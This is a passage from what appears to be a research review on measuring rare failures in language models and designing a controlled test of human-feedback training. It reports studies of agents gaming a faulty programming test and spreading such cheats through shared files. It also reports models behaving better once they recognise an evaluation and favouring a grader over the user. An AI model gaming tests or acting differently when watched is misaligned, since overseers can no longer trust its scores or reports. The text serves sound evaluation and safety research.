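Wu and Hilton tested importance sampling and the activation method on very small models with one to four layers, and on outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They used about 4.3 billion real samples to determine the true values. Both methods beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton still value the activation method because some failures may be almost impossible to find by search. They compare this to a cryptographic hash, which scrambles its input. Treating the hash's outputs as random gives an estimate of how likely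 a chosen output is, even though finding an input that produces it is infeasible.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, examined how these methods fail. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no examples and estimated their probability as zero. The activation method gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest outputs. Parulekar and Liu's own method treats a rare event as a chain of more common steps, much as a one-in-a-million event could be split into six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. Its estimates were less biased, but some were much too low.

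Which method is best depends on how costly an underestimate is. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$ by

$$\frac{p}{q}-\ln\frac{p}{q}-1$$

The scoring rule penalizes underestimates more heavily, giving 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 to one ten times too high, where lower is better. The activation method beat Parulekar and Liu's under this rule, but theirs usually won when both kinds of error were penalized about equally. A developer deciding whether to release a medical assistant should probably accept some overestimation, but one choosing which of many alarms to investigate may prefer the less biased method.

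All these results concern a single output token and inputs made of randomly chosen tokens. Wu and Hilton suggest extending the idea to failures such as buggy code by using another model's verdict to define $C$. The estimate would then describe how often that model reports a bug, including its mistakes.

### Searching with other models

Developers increasingly use models to search for failures. In a typical automated audit, one model invents a situation and plays the user, the model under test responds, and a third model grades the conversation. This can cover long conversations and simulated tools that would take people months to test. Anthropic's audits in 2026, for example, revealed misconduct that its blackmail test had stopped detecting. But an audit finds a failure only if the first model creates a situation that triggers it and the grader can recognise it.

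To study which model should search for failures, Jones and colleagues compared a strong, expensive model with a weaker one that could write 10 to 100 times as many requests for the same cost. Their forecasts identified the better choice 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often. When the choice made a difference of more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

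Finding a failure in an audit shows that the model can fail in that way, but not how often it will. Suppose an auditor creates a conflict between two instructions in 600 of 1,000 conversations, and the model mishandles 5% of those conflicts. That is 30 failures, or an apparent rate of 3%. If such conflicts occur in one real request in 10,000, the real rate is five failures per million requests. Another audit might not test the conflict and so find no failures, but that would not show that the model is safe.

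Wu and Hilton point out that any search method can also estimate how often failures occur if researchers can calculate how likely each input is under the search and in real use. The likelihood in real use is usually unknown for conversations that a model invents. Jones and colleagues add that a search can find failures too rare to matter and miss common ones by testing the wrong inputs.

Records of real use can show how often failures occur if they also record how much use there was. Pan and colleagues studied 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 when self-driving test cars from four companies left autonomous mode on California roads. The companies rank differently by total events than by events per mile. Waymo's rate seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but its events were more unevenly spread over time than independent failures would be, and after accounting for this, the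 decline could have been due to chance. Measuring an AI assistant's failure rate would similarly require the number of requests or tool calls, and failures would probably cluster when one faulty update affects many users at once.

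## How should a test of these claims be designed?

Few studies have changed only the feedback and then measured reliability on unfamiliar tasks. A direct test needs a claim precise enough to be proved wrong. One such claim is that training a model with human feedback on hard tasks changes how reliably it handles cases the training did not cover, compared with the same model without that feedback.

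Released products differ in size, pretraining text and tools as well as in human feedback, so comparing them cannot test these claims. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju came closer by testing the same four models after each stage of training. But the models had also had more training in total by each later stage, and the feedback was on general conversations rather than hard tasks.

### One starting model, three kinds of training

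A cleaner experiment would take one model that has already learned from demonstrations, make three copies and train each differently.

| Copy | Further training | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Imitating experts' answers | Hard |
| Ordinary-feedback | RLHF | Ordinary |
| Hard-feedback | RLHF | Hard |

The hard-feedback and demonstration copies see the same prompts, so a difference between them comes from the kind of training. Comparing the two feedback copies, which get the same kind of training, shows the effect of the tasks. All three copies should use the same amount of computation, because otherwise one might do better just because it trained more. The feedback copies should also learn from the same number of human judgments, even though hard tasks take longer to judge.

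Researchers could train a fourth copy on the hard tasks with gold labels as its reward. If it became more reliable and the hard-feedback copy did not, the cause would probably be the human judgments rather than reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues included a comparison of this kind. The dispute over their missing stories shows why researchers should record exactly what the policy and the reward model receive.

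Training is partly random, so one run of each copy is not enough. Yang and colleagues' two runs of the same medical training differed by about 3 points. Five runs per copy, each with a different random seed, would give 15 models. The researchers should decide beforehand which checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) they will test, because quality can peak and then fall. Choosing the best checkpoint afterwards would favor whichever copy's quality varied most.

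### Tasks the training did not cover

Before training starts, the researchers would reserve whole types of constraint for the test, because changing only the number in a familiar constraint, such as a limit on daily hours, would hardly make a new case. A separate team should write the test tasks so that nobody chooses training prompts to suit them. The test should also include some familiar types of constraint, because a copy of the model that improves only on those has learned narrow habits.

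Each task would come in four equally difficult versions, as in *Humanity's First Exam*, and each model would answer every version four times. Comparing versions would show how much wording affects the results, and comparing repeats how much they vary by chance. The main measure could be the share of tasks on which a model gets all four versions right, using one run of each.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting a model's randomness to zero to make repeats agree, unless the aim is to study the model at that setting. A model that gets a true-or-false question right 60% of the time would then always get it right, and one that gets it right 40% of the time would always get it wrong. This makes the repeats more consistent, but it also increases the differences between questions and may shift the average score.

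Experts with no time limit would supply the gold labels. Other reviewers would judge a sample of the same answers, with a few minutes for each. The test would record their approval separately from the gold labels, and the most useful number would be how many wrong answers they accept from each copy of the model.

### Saying in advance what would count against the claim

Researchers who choose their analysis after seeing the results can usually find one that supports their claim. They should therefore publish the main measure, the comparison and the decision rule before they see the results. The rule might, for example, treat a change of less than 5 percentage points as too small to matter.

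| 95% interval for the change in correctness on uncovered tasks | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Entirely above zero | Feedback on hard tasks improved reliability |
| Entirely below zero | It harmed reliability |
| Entirely between −5 and +5 points | Any change is too small to matter, which counts against the claim |
| Anything else | Inconclusive |

A very precise test could detect a change that is real but too small to matter. A wide confidence interval that includes zero is inconclusive, although people often read it as "no effect". If accuracy does not change after training but reviewers working under a time limit accept more wrong answers, the training has made mistakes harder to catch.

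Researchers should also test the same rule on cases with a known answer. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. The true difference is zero, so a method that often finds one is faulty. False differences are a real danger. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing models, reports that one model tested twice can differ from itself by more than the published gap between two models. Researchers could also test whether the rule detects a fault planted in a model, such as the biases in CHERRL.

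*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), a set of 17 experiments on AI agents, is an example of careful planning. Before each experiment, Vaid recorded the design, sample size, main outcome, analysis code and a predicted range for each result. Vaid chose the sample sizes by simulating experiments with rates observed earlier.

### How many tasks are enough?

If a model passes a share $p$ of $n$ independent tasks, the 95% margin of error is about

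$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

ComplexConstraints has 75 tasks, which gives a margin of error of 11 points at a pass rate of 40%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 40.4% in June 2026 was therefore consistent with a true rate from about 29% to 52%. The margin on the difference between two such scores is about 16 points if each model has its own tasks. Gemini's 5.5-point lead over Claude Opus 4.8 could easily have been noise. With 1,500 tasks per copy, the margin on a difference falls to 3.5 points.

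Giving both copies the same tasks narrows it further. Miller's formula for the variance of the difference is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s_A)+\mathrm{Var}(s_B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_A,s_B)}{n}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two copies' scores on the same task. The covariance is positive when they tend to find the same tasks hard, and subtracting it removes the luck of having drawn an easy or hard set. Suppose 1,500 tasks turn out like this:

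| | Hard-feedback copy passes | Hard-feedback copy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-feedback copy passes | 480 | 120 |
| Ordinary-feedback copy fails | 180 | 720 |

The two copies pass 44% and 40% of the tasks. Only the 300 tasks that one copy passes and the other fails help show which is better. The first copy passes 180 of these and the second passes 120. The margin of error on the 4-point difference is 2.3 points if the analysis pairs the results by task and 3.5 points if it doesn't.

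Repeated runs help much less than extra tasks do. With $K$ runs per task, the variance of an average score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

Here $x$ is a model's true chance of success on a task, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of its result on that task from one run to the next. More runs shrink only the second term. Miller works through a case in which the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives these margins:

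| Tasks | Runs per task | Total answers | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 1 | 75 | 11.3 |
| 75 | 4 | 300 | 8.0 |
| 75 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 6.5 |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 5.7 |

Testing a model once on each of 300 tasks gives a narrower margin of error than testing it any number of times on 75 tasks. The test still needs to repeat some tasks, because measuring consistency requires more than one answer to the same task.

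Related questions also provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller accounted for this overlap, the standard error (the margin divided by 1.96) was three times what the usual formula gives. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. If they are half their proper size, a reported margin of 3 points should be 6.

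In the proposed experiment, the four versions of a task therefore count as one task. Types of constraint need the same care because the claim is about new types. If 1,500 tasks use only ten new types, the test has sampled only ten types. If they use 50 types with 30 tasks each, and results within a type have a correlation of just 0.05, each group of 30 provides about as much information as 12 independent tasks. Using 150 types with ten tasks each would be better.

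Finally, the 15 models vary because of their random seeds. Yang and colleagues' two runs suggest a standard deviation of roughly 2 points between otherwise identical runs. With one run per copy, this variation alone would give a difference between copies a margin of error of 5.5 points, and adding tasks would not reduce it. Five runs per copy reduce it to about 2.5 points. Combined with the paired margin of 2.3, the total is about 3.4 points.

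An experiment of this size would have just over an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points. If the true difference were zero, the experiment would have about a two-thirds chance of producing an interval narrow enough to show that any change is too small to matter. These figures are a best case, since they depend on the tasks being independent and leave out the uncertainty in estimating variation from only five runs.

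### Leaked tasks and biased graders

A model that has seen the answers, as some agents had on GAIA, will look reliable on tasks it could not otherwise do. In the proposed experiment, test tasks that leaked into the pretraining text would affect every copy, because all of them start from the same model. Test tasks that leaked into the hard training prompts would distort the comparison more. If 10% of the test tasks leaked this way and the hard-feedback copy solved all of them, but only 40% of the rest, it would score 46%. That is a false gain of 6 points, which is larger than the change the experiment is meant to detect.

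The team that writes the test tasks should keep them private until training is over. It could also write some new tasks afterwards and check whether scores on them are lower than on the original tasks. Agents should have no access to the open web unless the task requires it. If it does, the researchers should search the logs for visits to pages with answers.

Fifteen models answering 1,500 tasks in four versions, four times each, would produce 360,000 answers, far more than experts could label. An automatic grader therefore has to mark most of them, and it must not be one that any copy was trained against. Even a new grader can share weaknesses with the old one, since Mahmoud and colleagues found that strong and weak graders make much the same kinds of mistakes.

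Grading errors matter most when they favour one copy. Suppose both feedback copies are correct on 40% of tasks, and the grader accepts 95% of correct answers from each. If it accepts 5% of the ordinary-feedback copy's wrong answers but 15% of the hard-feedback copy's, the measured pass rates will be 41% and 47%. Testing on more tasks would make this false gap look more certain.

Experts can correct it by labelling a random sample from each copy. If $t$ is the share of right answers that the grader accepts and $f$ the share of wrong ones, the true rate is

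$$c=\frac{\text{reported pass rate}-f}{t-f}$$

For the hard-feedback copy, this gives the correct value, $(0.47-0.15)/(0.95-0.15)=0.40$. Estimating $f$ requires a fairly large sample of wrong answers. With 200, the uncertainty in $f$ alone puts a margin of nearly 4 points on the corrected rate, and with 1,000 the margin is under 2. Each copy needs its own estimate of $f$, because using a single value for both would defeat the purpose of the correction.

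Vaid's experiments show why such checks are worthwhile. A program flagged suspected cheating, then language models that were not told the experimental condition checked every flagged answer and a random tenth of the others. In the first experiment, the models confirmed only 78% of the flags. Vaid revised the program, and over the next six experiments the models confirmed at least 99%. These figures measure agreement between two automatic methods, so human labels on a sample would have made the evidence stronger.

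### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it can tell that someone is testing it. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research's work with OpenAI has shown that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how models behave. That work also found that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over a user's instructions as reinforcement learning progresses.

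A copy of a model trained with feedback on hard tasks and a copy trained with ordinary feedback could differ in how often they recognize a test. Suppose the ordinary-feedback copy breaks a rule in 6% of runs, whether or not the task looks like a test. The hard-feedback copy also breaks it in 6% of realistic runs, but in only 2% of runs with obvious signs of a test. An experiment that used only tasks with those signs would suggest that feedback on hard tasks had cut violations by two-thirds, even though it had made no difference in ordinary use.

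Researchers could check whether a model behaves differently when a task looks like a benchmark by giving it two versions of each task. One version would have a tidy brief and a file path that names the test, while the other would have the untidy documents and irrelevant messages of a real job. If the gap between versions is larger for one copy of the model than for another, the first copy's benchmark score is misleading. This method can only detect responses to signs of testing that the researchers thought of, so they should also take some tasks from real work, with permission.

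OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model trained for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways its pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring before restoring limited use. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. A good result in the proposed experiment would therefore support a claim only about the types of task tested, and monitoring would still be necessary.

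### Failures that appear only in groups

The protocol so far tests one model at a time, but companies increasingly run agents in teams that read each other's work. Vaid, at Harvard Business School, studied whether cheating spreads between such agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one test that every correct program would fail, because the test's expected answer was wrong. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code to suit particular tests and to report a task they could not complete.

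When working alone, 7% of agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file of their teammates' programs, each labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if not. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheating program labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Changing one detail at a time helped to explain why agents cheated. Some agents worked alone with no example to copy, but read a sentence saying that the system accepts programs that pass the visible tests. Of these, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty file and no such sentence. The label on the cheat also mattered, but rejecting the cheat was a weak defence against further cheating. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still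 cheated.

Timing also mattered. After a teammate posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat with no label, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70% compared with 32%). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39% compared with 32%).

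The main effect is far too large to be chance, and Vaid found it in every OpenAI model tested and in two small open models. It is less certain how widely the effect applies. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and the first 14 experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna. The experiments with networks of 256 agents involved thousands of agents but only two problems, which limits how far their results generalise. Cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on one problem, but none of the 3,055 agents working on the other cheated.

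Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that alignment training may partly explain this, but also cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The models and set-ups differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of training. Running Vaid's experiment on the three copies could isolate it. Each copy would work alone, beside honest teammates, and beside a teammate whose cheat is labelled accepted or rejected.

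The analysis would have to treat each team as one observation, because one agent's cheating can change how the whole team behaves. A hundred teams of 16 agents are closer to 100 independent observations than to 1,600. Pan and colleagues also warn that agents based on the same model tend to fail together, so a majority vote among them may correct few errors.

There is some evidence of similar spread outside experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case in which unwanted behaviour seems to have spread among agents after they found a shared message board. It cautions that the agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the strength of the influence is unclear.

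### Who could run it?

A university could run the experiment on an open model with a few billion parameters, much as Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B. The result might not hold for leading models, and only their developers can train those in three different ways. Outsiders would need the comparison copies as well as the finished model, and companies do not normally release those copies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also argues that testing only the final checkpoint misses risks that arise earlier in development.

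In the autumn of 2026, two companies began giving outside evaluators more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. METR publishes its own findings, but Anthropic can require it to remove some sensitive information.

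METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help competitors. METR could disclose that the redactions existed. A report on feedback training would face the same difficulty, because the details of data, rewards and computation needed to check that the comparison was fair are also commercially valuable.

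OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's assessors. METR's part comes closest to what the experiment needs. Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR can study misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, sample answers from its checkpoints and read records of its training. This access could show how behaviour changed during the run, but showing whether human feedback on hard tasks caused the change would also require a matched copy trained differently.

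Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models, starting in early December. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will report which access requests the company refuses. But it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so testers working under the same terms could not publish anything about the comparison copies. Transluce also says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

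Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say OpenAI's scheme falls short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman, its chief executive, promised in September. One objection is that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) likewise says that nobody has settled what evaluators should see, how they should report it or who should pay.

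The protocol requires less access than an employee has, but of a different kind. A developer would train the copies according to an agreed plan, perhaps using one of its smaller models to limit the cost. An outside team would write the test tasks, keep them secret until the copies were final, and arrange the grading. Before training began, the developer would have to agree to let the team publish every copy's scores, including any that showed the training had made the model worse.
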